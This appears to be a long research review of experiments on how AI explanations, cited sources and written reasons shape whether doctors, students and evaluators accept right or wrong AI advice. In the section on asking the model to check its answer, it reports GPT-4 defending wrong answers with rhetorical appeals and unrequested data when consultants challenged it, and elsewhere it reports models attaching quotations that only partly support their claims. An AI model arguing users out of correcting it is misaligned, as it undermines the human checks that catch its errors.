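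The researchers conclude that expertise, which Columbia DBMI calls a firewall, protects doctors from plausible but wrong explanations. A layperson uses an explanation to form an opinion, whereas a clinician already has one. Xu told Zewe that the clinician "checks the AI against their own training, so a bad explanation gets caught".

### How much accuracy could wrong advice cost?

If the physicians were right in 11.5% of cases on their own, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Lay people started near 70% and lost 21.1 points with written explanations. The physicians could not have lost that much, however readily they accepted wrong advice.

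The number of cases was also small. Each of the eight combinations had about 19 physicians on average, and each physician saw two or three wrong diagnoses from the classifier. That makes about 48 answers to wrong advice per combination, of which the physicians would have got five or six right without the classifier. Even if they had abandoned half of those correct answers to follow it, the change would have been about three answers, which is easily within chance variation.

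A physician could also believe a wrong explanation without affecting the score. Suppose a patient had Lyme disease, the physician first typed ringworm, and the classifier then suggested eczema with a persuasive explanation. If the physician switched to eczema, the answer would still be scored as wrong, even though the physician had shown the same deference to the classifier that the researchers worry about in lay people. This could not happen in the lay task because it had only two options, so anyone who switched to a wrong diagnosis had started with the right one.

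Physicians' initial diagnoses were wrong in nearly nine cases out of ten, so it is hard to believe that they caught bad explanations by comparing them with those diagnoses. They may instead have been slow to accept any advice. After they saw the classifier's diagnosis, which was right in about 79% of cases, their own top-ranked diagnosis was right in only about 33%. Their accuracy rises to about 60% if a right answer anywhere among their three diagnoses counts, so many seem to have added the classifier's suggestion below their own first choice. A physician who did the same with wrong suggestions would look resilient without having recognised any of them as wrong.

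Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the lay and physician tasks are not directly comparable. Naming a skin disease from one photograph, without a history or an examination, is very difficult, so the low score does not mean that they recruited unusually weak doctors. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with several of the same diseases. Primary care physicians put the right diagnosis first in 14% of cases, and board-certified dermatologists did so in only 27%.

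The hospital clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues started with higher accuracy than Xu's physicians, and their accuracy fell when they saw biased predictions. The two groups had different tasks and saw different kinds of advice, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little support to the idea that doctors are generally protected from misleading advice.

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a more direct test, which separates people who began with the right answer from those who did not. In it, 257 Chinese medical students received written cases with five possible diagnoses and advice from GPT-4o, with or without reasons. They divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses before and after seeing the advice. When the advice was wrong, students who had started with the right diagnosis gave it 35.7% afterwards without reasons and 21.3% with them. Students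 who had started with a wrong diagnosis gave the right one 4.9% without reasons and 3.6% with them. The reasons therefore lowered the share given to the right diagnosis by 14.4 points in the first group and 1.3 points in the second.

On these figures, the average extra loss from the reasons depends heavily on how many people began with the right answer. If 11.5% of a group did, the loss would be (0.115 × 14.4) + (0.885 × 1.3), or 2.8 points. If 69.7% did, as among Xu's lay participants, it would be 10.4 points. A researcher looking only at the averages might call the first group resilient and the second gullible, although the calculation assumes that people in both groups respond to reasons in the same way.

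RSR, the share of right answers that people keep despite wrong advice, would avoid most of this problem. The data to calculate it exist, because the human-first physicians answered both before and after the advice, but Xu and colleagues report changes in accuracy instead. The ratio would also be very imprecise, with five or six relevant answers in each combination.

### Medical students on the same task

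The medical students' results best support the researchers' interpretation, because the students did the same open-ended task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues classified participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the classifier was wrong. The deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (P = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

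This definition counts people as deferential for being wrong, whether or not they followed the classifier. A physician who ignores all advice and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing two cases in a row, so most such physicians would count as fully deferential. For a lay person who is right 69.7% of the time, the chance is 9%.

Slightly lower unaided accuracy among students could therefore explain the whole gap. If students working alone were right in 7.8% of cases, 85% would miss both, 6.7 points more than the physicians, even if they deferred no more than the physicians did. The researchers did not adjust for unaided accuracy, though they did adjust for self-rated knowledge and years of experience, which may remove part of this effect. Their comparison also pools all four kinds of advice, so it may show that physicians are generally harder to mislead than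 students, but it cannot show that this holds for written reasons in particular.

Columbia DBMI says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", which is a stronger claim than the preprint's figures support. Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16.4 points less likely to be deferential. Those with more than 20 years were only 3.1 points less likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most experienced groups were probably small, so the figures neither show nor rule out a steady trend.

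Deferential people were also less accurate to begin with. Among lay participants, the deferential group scored 65.8% without the classifier and the others 72.5%. The same definition would produce some of this gap by itself, since more accurate people are more likely to get at least one of the classifier's errors right. It is still plausible that people who know least rely most on advice, and Khanna and colleagues also found that uncertain students were harmed most by wrong advice that came with reasons.

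### Seeing the advice first

The share of physicians who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher among those who saw written explanations before answering than among those who answered first. This was the largest increase for any kind of advice, but the average group had only about 19 physicians, so it amounts to three or four people. Adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took reduces the difference to 12.1 points, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.150; confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6 points).

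When physicians saw only the diagnosis, the order made almost no difference to them after adjustment. This is at least consistent with the idea that early reasons are harder to disregard than an early answer. Among lay people, the AI-first order raised the deferential share by 8.4 points on average, but this difference was again not statistically significant. Neither group's final accuracy differed noticeably between the two orders.

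Besides the order, the experiment changed whether participants could see the advice when they gave their final answer. Human-first participants could, but for AI-first participants it had already disappeared. They might have forgotten part of the explanation or thought again, and either could hide some of the harm from seeing the advice early.

Even so, the preprint calls the result "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, and Columbia DBMI presents the effect on physicians as established. The advice may well be sound, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

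*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested specialists on a narrower question, whether a lesion was melanoma or harmless. The 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of cancers and the share of harmless lesions identified correctly. With the explanations, which did not come from a language model, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

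## Dermatologists shown answers with cited sources

A citation gives readers a rationale they can check against a text the model did not write. A doctor who doubts an answer can open the guideline it cites, whereas lay people misled by GPT-4V's account of an irregular mole had only the photograph to compare it with. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports a company estimate that 40% of physicians use OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references.

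Doctors also rate cited answers highly. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows the text behind its references. UroBot scored 84% for the verifiability of its sources and ChatGPT scored 35%. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians judged answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, and preferred its answers for source quality and verifiability. Spichak, describing what appears to be the same preprint, notes that OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians.

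These ratings show that doctors like citations, but not whether citations help them catch a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues came closer to testing that with 46 physicians from 21 countries, all of whom assess skin conditions in their work. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources, for a total of 736 pairs of decisions.

### How the system chooses its sources

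The researchers built a system called CORA that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, which legal research tools also use, software fetches documents related to the question and a language model answers from them. For the physicians' questions, CORA searched 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook, in five steps:

1. A language model plans the search. It chooses where to look and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
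2. The system fetches the 50 passages closest in meaning to the search text.
3. The planning model judges whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question and, if not, states what is missing.
4. If something is missing, the model rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds in all.
5. Another model ranks everything found and passes the best ten passages to the answering model, which picks an option and lists the passages it used.

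The search ends after the third round even if the passages are still insufficient, and the answering model gets whatever was found. The list of passages it used is also only the model's own report. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes how a model can answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document that superficially matches the answer, such as one that shares words with it. Such a citation is unfaithful even if the document supports the answer, because the model did not use the document to reach it.

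The answering model, Llama-4 Scout, showed physicians its chosen option and the cited passages but gave no argument connecting them, so physicians had to work out the connection themselves. To help them, the same model highlighted relevant sentences without being told which option it had chosen, so the highlighting could not favour that option. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than its publisher's reputation.

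### Answers before and after

Physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own. The study invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Physicians at every level of experience improved on average, but overall they remained less accurate than CORA, which by the published counts was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

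The study had no group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from a second look. The counts suggest this effect was small, because all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA had the right answer. In another 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong, and no physician corrected the error.

The central result concerns the decisions where one of them was right and the other wrong:

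| | Physician saw support in the sources | Physician saw no support | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The right-hand column gives the RAIR and RSR, the shares of good advice taken and bad advice resisted. Each is an average of the two columns before it, weighted by the number of decisions:

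**RAIR = (121 × 76.9% + 50 × 34.0%) ÷ 171 = 64.3%**

**RSR = (23 × 34.8% + 25 × 92.0%) ÷ 48 = 64.6%**

The two totals are nearly equal, but the rates in almost every group of decisions were different. Physicians who saw no support in the sources usually rejected even good advice. Those who saw support barely distinguished good advice from bad. They switched to right advice 76.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 65.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

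The physicians' protection against wrong advice therefore depended heavily on how well they judged the sources, and that judgement was only a weak guide to whether the advice was right. They saw support for 71% of the right advice in the table and 48% of the wrong advice. Rejecting advice they saw as unsupported also lost them some right answers. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where the physician saw no support, so always switching to its answer would have produced 50 right answers, compared with the physicians' 40. With a less accurate system, the same scepticism would have produced more right answers than always switching.

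The physicians judged only 60.6% of individual citations supportive, so they were not especially generous raters. They appear to have found support in about 77% of decisions, an estimate based on their final accuracy, which was 87.7% where they saw support, 65.5% where they did not, and 82.6% overall. An answer could have up to five citations, so a convincing passage could appear alongside several weak ones.

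The table accounts for 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned. If the paper counts RSR in the usual way, the other six must be cases where CORA agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway. Perhaps poor sources made a good answer look doubtful, but the totals cannot confirm this.

Dermatologists took advice less readily in an earlier web experiment, reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where the RAIR was 10.0% and the RSR was 85.6%. That experiment used a different task and a different system, so the comparison cannot show that CORA's citations caused the difference.

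### Did the sources change their minds?

Physicians kept a right answer in only eight of the 23 decisions where they saw support for CORA's wrong one. They may have changed their answers because of the sources. The paper's abstract comes close to saying this when it states that citations "created an important asymmetry", and its discussion suggests that a citation on the right topic may be more dangerous than no citation if it does not establish the answer.

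But the physicians themselves decided which sources were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer and just before deciding whether to switch, so convincing sources were not assigned at random. A physician who had guessed might have found CORA's answer persuasive by itself and then read the passages generously, while one who was sure of the diagnosis might have dismissed the same passages. If 23 of the 48 decisions were mostly of the first kind and 25 mostly of the second, the bottom row of the table could look the same even if the sources had changed nobody's mind. Rating the sources may also have influenced the decisions, since it is awkward to say that a source supports an answer and then reject the answer.

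Physicians who rated the same question showed moderate to high agreement on whether its answer had support, although they agreed less about individual citations. This is some evidence that the ratings reflected the texts and not just each reader's state of mind. But a difficult question could also produce agreement by making many physicians both unsure of themselves and lenient in judging the sources.

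A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't establish whether the citations helped or harmed physicians overall. If physicians given bare answers would have kept 50% of their right answers against wrong advice, the citations protected them on average by raising that share (RSR) to 64.6%, even though the physicians who found the sources convincing did badly. If they would have kept 80%, the citations did harm by lowering RSR.

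The numbers in the bottom row are also small. A simple 95% confidence interval for eight out of 23 runs from about 19% to 55%, and for 23 out of 25 from about 75% to 98%. The true intervals may be wider, because physicians could contribute more than one decision. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the 34.8% is a rough figure. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their limitations, where they call the estimates of harm "imprecise and observational" and claim only that perceived support predicted whether physicians deferred to CORA.

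### How a real source can seem to support a wrong answer

Invented references may no longer be the main worry in medical tools built on retrieval. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but it did not check whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. Citing a real source for a claim it does not support is a form of misgrounding, which is harder to spot than a fabrication because a reader who looks up the reference will find it.

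An invented case shows how this could happen in dermatology. A 30-year-old with coeliac disease has clusters of intensely itchy blisters on both elbows. The right answer is dermatitis herpetiformis, a skin condition linked to gluten. A model answers bullous pemphigoid, a blistering disease mostly of older people, and cites a textbook passage that lists itchy blisters as a symptom. The passage is genuine and accurate, and it matches the patient's main complaint. A busy physician asked whether it supports the answer could reasonably say yes. But itchy blisters fit both diseases, and the passage does not mention the elbows or the coeliac disease, which distinguish the two.

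The physician has to notice what the passage leaves out, which requires some idea of the competing diagnosis. Highlighting may not help much, since it draws attention to what the passage includes.

A source can also support most of a statement but not all of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from four heart and diabetes guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not when to start. GLM-5.2 recommended specific doses of two statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, but the sentence it quoted named only the drugs. The missing details may be correct, but a reader who sees that the drug names match could easily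 assume that the quotation covers the doses too.

Many of the models in this test are much newer than Llama-4 Scout, and the strongest almost never misquote. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Full support reached 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model. In most failures, the model added details to an otherwise supported claim. In others, it made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did, or extended it to patients the guideline did not cover. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim.

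These figures understate how much support a careful reader could find for the models' claims. When Zhang and colleagues used another model to search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Much of the missing evidence was in those sections, but Claude had quoted too little of it. Most models did better when told to support every point of a claim, though a gap remained. On the other hand, the researchers wrote questions that the guidelines could answer, and guidelines often don't answer real patients' questions.

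Earlier results were poor even when readers could use the whole source. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

Whether a source supports a claim is also a separate question from whether the claim is true. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outdated guideline can fully support bad advice, and a claim can be right even if the quotation given for it is inadequate. Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, which is a little too strong because a source can itself be wrong.

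### What a randomised test would vary

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether answers came with sources, though their participants were lay people. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model. When the answers had no explanation, adding links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%.

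The researchers found that the links were real, relevant and generally accurate, so the sources beside a wrong answer could expose it. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it. The experiment shows that good sources can help people reject a wrong answer, but it does not show what happens when the sources appear to support one.

Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link, and participants opened one in only about 28% of the tasks that had links but no explanation. Participants still agreed less with wrong answers when they had links. Credibility alone should have made them agree more with wrong answers as well as right ones, which counts against Warren and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their contents. If only those who clicked changed their behaviour,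 their agreement with wrong answers must have fallen by about 36 percentage points (10.0 ÷ 0.279), which is believable for people who had just read a page contradicting Theta. Chanda's physicians had the passages in front of them and had to rate each one, so they probably checked more than doctors would in a clinic.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) varied the quality of the citations. Citations raised readers' trust in an answer by 0.39 points on the study's scale, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Readers evidently noticed something wrong with the random citations, yet they trusted those answers as much as answers without citations, and perhaps slightly more. A random citation is easier to spot than a passage about the right disease, and the study measured trust rather than decisions.

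Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the question for physicians. It would independently vary whether the answer is right and whether the sources support it, only match its topic, contradict it or are absent. Physicians would also record their confidence before seeing the model's answer, because confidence is the most likely alternative explanation for the original result. Half of them could skip rating the sources, to test whether rating changes what physicians do next.

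Such a trial would have to be much larger. Detecting a fall in RSR from 80% to 60% takes roughly 80 decisions per condition in which the physician is initially right and the model is wrong. Comparing wrong answers with topical, contradictory and absent sources would therefore take 240 such decisions, while Chanda and colleagues had 48. If physicians were initially right as often as in that study, the trial would need about 230 of them, each seeing two wrong answers. About 58 would be enough if half of each physician's 16 answers were wrong, but physicians might then stop trusting the system for reasons unrelated to its sources.

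## Experiments that add or remove only the written reasons

In several experiments outside medicine, law and auditing, some people saw only a model's answer and others saw the answer with written reasons. This is closer to the comparison that the CORA study lacked.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for ideas with a social benefit. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not. Some evaluators worked without a model, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

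*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the latest version of the paper. Recommendations without reasons improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding reasons made evaluators follow GPT-4 more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, some of which were wrong, and so turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Evaluators given reasons also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly going against a flawed recommendation.

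Wright gives no sizes for these effects, but earlier versions of the paper give related figures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), adding reasons to the recommendation raised compliance by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria. Evaluators with GPT-4's help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. The later 2025 paper reports that evaluators who saw recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4. In the working paper of the same title, Lane and Boussioux give this as 19 percentage points, which is a larger effect.

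The versions also differ on whether the reasons did harm. In the 2025 version, both groups with GPT-4's help made better decisions than the group without it, whereas in the latest version only the group given recommendations without reasons did. The number of evaluators is the same, so the team probably reanalysed the same data. The finding that reasons increase compliance is more reliable because it appears in every version.

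More compliance did not produce better decisions, which is a little surprising. As with the skin photographs, the effect of adding reasons depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and reasons raised compliance by ten points for right and wrong recommendations alike. The share of correct decisions would then rise by (0.75 × 10) − (0.25 × 10) = 5 points. To cancel that improvement, compliance with wrong recommendations would have to rise three times as much as compliance with right ones. If GPT-4 was right more often than not, either its reasons raised compliance more when it was wrong, or decisions improved by too little for the study to detect.

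GPT-4's rejections could explain this, because a rationale for rejecting a proposal can name a specific flaw, which may be more convincing than general praise. If most of GPT-4's mistakes were wrongful rejections, evaluators would have repeated those mistakes without being any worse at judging the arguments.

A "wrongful" rejection here means only that the evaluator disagreed with the panel, which had four experts according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Nobody knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded. There were only 48 proposals, so the findings about GPT-4's errors may depend on about a dozen of them.

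### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of written reasons. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and asked them to judge whether the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were correct. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half the answers were wrong.

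The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw the model's full working, a summary of the working, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

**false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted**

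| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The researchers conclude that the full working and the one-sided argument are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not really support this. People who saw the full working accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than the answer-only group, and accepted practically the same share of wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was narrowly the largest in the study. False trust was highest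 in the group that saw no reasons, which the researchers attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in all of them, and the reasons seem to have helped people judge the answers.

The group shown arguments for and against accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as the answer-only group, but accepted right answers 7.3 points more often and wrong answers 7.3 points less often. No other format reduced the acceptance of wrong answers as much. The result is promising but weak, because each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements (25 people × 4 answers). A difference of 7.3 points could easily be chance, and the paper's tables include no significance tests.

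Showing arguments on both sides may also suit some readers better than others. People who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged correctly 64.0% of the time with arguments on both sides and 47.4% of the time with the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the answer judged correctly 61.5% of the time with the arguments and 80.0% of the time with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, so the reversal may be noise. If it is real, knowledgeable readers could abandon a sound judgement after reading a list of objections.

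Participants found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time, more often than any other format, and they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. They found the full working helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing working was apparently a useful warning sign, and a summary or a tidy argument written afterwards could remove that warning.

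### Does it matter how persuasive the reasons are?

In another experiment from May 2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues varied the tone of the reasons. Half of their 320 online participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half whether an adult earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, with no explanation or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive one. The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction whatever tone they requested, so the comparison isolates the effect of the text well.

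The team had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ noticeably between the four conditions (P = 0.44). Reliance rose, but only the neutral explanations clearly increased it over the bare prediction (P = 0.03). It seemed to taper off with the extreme explanations, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. An organisation that told its model to avoid persuasive language might therefore find that people relied on it just as much.

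GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. If explanations had raised reliance by five percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy would have risen by (0.7 × 5) − (0.3 × 5) = 2 percentage points. With 80 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a gain that small. However, in an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, and sometimes more. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling which predictions to follow.

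Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could notice when a confident explanation accompanied a wrong prediction. Professionals often discover such errors months later or never.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Written reasons helped a great deal in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong.

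| | Overall accuracy | Agreed with a right answer | Found the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the model's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's reasons | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With ChatGPT-5's reasons | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's reasons were the only group to score above the model's 60%. They scored 24 points higher than the answer-only group. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of the model's right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and eight from correcting more of its wrong ones (0.4 × 20.0). The improvement in correcting wrong answers is unusual among the experiments so far, since longer reasoning did not help radiologists reject GPT-4's wrong diagnoses.

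The evidence for better error correction is less certain than the evidence for higher accuracy. It comes from 80 answers per group, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one set is probably a copying mistake. Even the best group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

The expert explanations came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020), which found that explanations increased reliance even when the system was wrong. In the newer experiment, the expert explanations had much less effect than ChatGPT-5's, so the quality or style of the reasons probably matters as well as the type of question.

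The results were different for visual puzzles in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern, where explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing its explanation, which was either written or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed with the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

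In a larger puzzle experiment with 100 students, those who saw written reasons found the right answer 16.2% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the model's probabilities. The difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasons, while a network trained on such puzzles produced the probabilities, so one model's wrong answers may have been more tempting than the other's.

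According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper had "Persuasion Paradox" in its title. In August 2026, the researchers replaced the title and concluded that no form of support works best everywhere, a revision that fits their results better.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that reasons help more when they are in the same form as the problem. If ChatGPT-5's explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with causation, the reader can check this against the passage. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader must first translate it back into shapes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes earlier work by Helena Vasconcelos that is consistent with this. People are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task, and they tend to accept the answer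 when checking the explanation is as hard as doing the task themselves.

This is a plausible explanation for the contrast, but the experiments can't isolate it because they used different models as well as different tasks. Claude's explanations may have been worse, as it sometimes needed help counting the shapes in a puzzle.

### Right advice with wrong reasons

In the experiments above, a decision counts as a success if the person reaches the right answer. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) examines how people perform the same task later without support. Its 160 participants first identified the architectural styles of buildings with no help, advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect explanations.

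People who had received correct advice with wrong explanations did worse when they had to work alone. They also gave poorer accounts of how to recognise the styles, which suggests that they had learned the false reasons. The wrong explanations harmed performance during the assisted stage too.

RAIR would not detect this damage, because it counts a switch to a right answer as a success whatever the person now believes about the reasons. Suppose a trainee accepts a correct diagnosis of heart disease along with the false claim that high blood pressure causes bruising. The trainee may look for bruises in the next patient and will be less able to spot the same mistake in a later rationale. An experienced cardiologist would pick up far fewer false beliefs this way, so the danger is probably greatest for trainees and for professionals working outside their usual field.

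### Asking the model to check its answer

In all these experiments, people read a fixed explanation. In practice they can also question the model, though this may not help them find mistakes. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When the consultants tried to validate its output, GPT-4 often defended its answer more forcefully. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* describes replies that appealed to logic, trust and emotion and included large amounts of data and analysis the consultants had not requested.

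Accounts of the study's size differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants, while Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, mention 72. Perhaps 244 took part and 72 of them challenged the model. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 validation attempts, which would be nearly two for each of the 72.

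Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but this evidence does not support so broad a claim. The accounts describe how GPT-4 responded to challenges but mention no comparison group whose model conceded its errors. Measuring how much the arguing affected decisions would require such a group. The writer Stephen Downes points out that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it did not, some of what the researchers saw as resistance may have been a legitimate defence of a reasonable view.

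The study still gives a good reason not to treat a model's defence of its answer as a second opinion. A consultant who asks GPT-4 whether its market forecast is sound gets more text from the same source, after spending more time on the forecast. Checking the forecast against the sales figures would give independent evidence.

### How far the results apply to licensed professionals

The MIT Solve experiment offers the best evidence that written reasons influence experts too. Lane and colleagues found a similar effect on compliance among experts and non-experts. In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Boussioux says that experts examined GPT-4's suggestions more critically but still agreed with them most of the time. That agreement may have been correct. Screening competition entries also differs from signing a diagnosis or an audit opinion, and the experts could not lose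 a licence over a bad decision.

The sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over to medical, legal and audit work. In the student experiments, models were wrong on 40% to 50% of the questions, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Palod and colleagues recruited people who could not verify the answers, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgement. A specialist can usually check answers better than those participants could, although a family doctor reading about a rare disease may be in much the same position as they were. Licensed professionals have stronger reasons to check, but they may have less time.

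The difference between the results for logic questions and puzzles may be more useful than any single percentage. Much work in radiology and dermatology involves comparing words with an image, as the puzzles did. Lay people who read written explanations of skin photographs followed wrong advice more often. Legal work seems closer to the LSAT, where written reasons worked best.

A reader can check an LSAT argument using only what is on the page, but legal memos rest on statutes and judgments that the lawyer may not have read. Suppose a model advises that a tenant can end a lease early and cites two cases. The lawyer can tell from the memo whether the conclusion follows from the cases as described, but has to look them up to learn whether they exist and support the point.

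## Law students working with and without model assistance

In three randomised trials, all co-written by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, law students did realistic legal work with and without a model's help. In the largest, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), students completed six assignments that a new associate at a law firm might receive: a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, a letter about a covenant not to compete, and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

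Each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that uses RAG, and o1-preview is a reasoning model from OpenAI.

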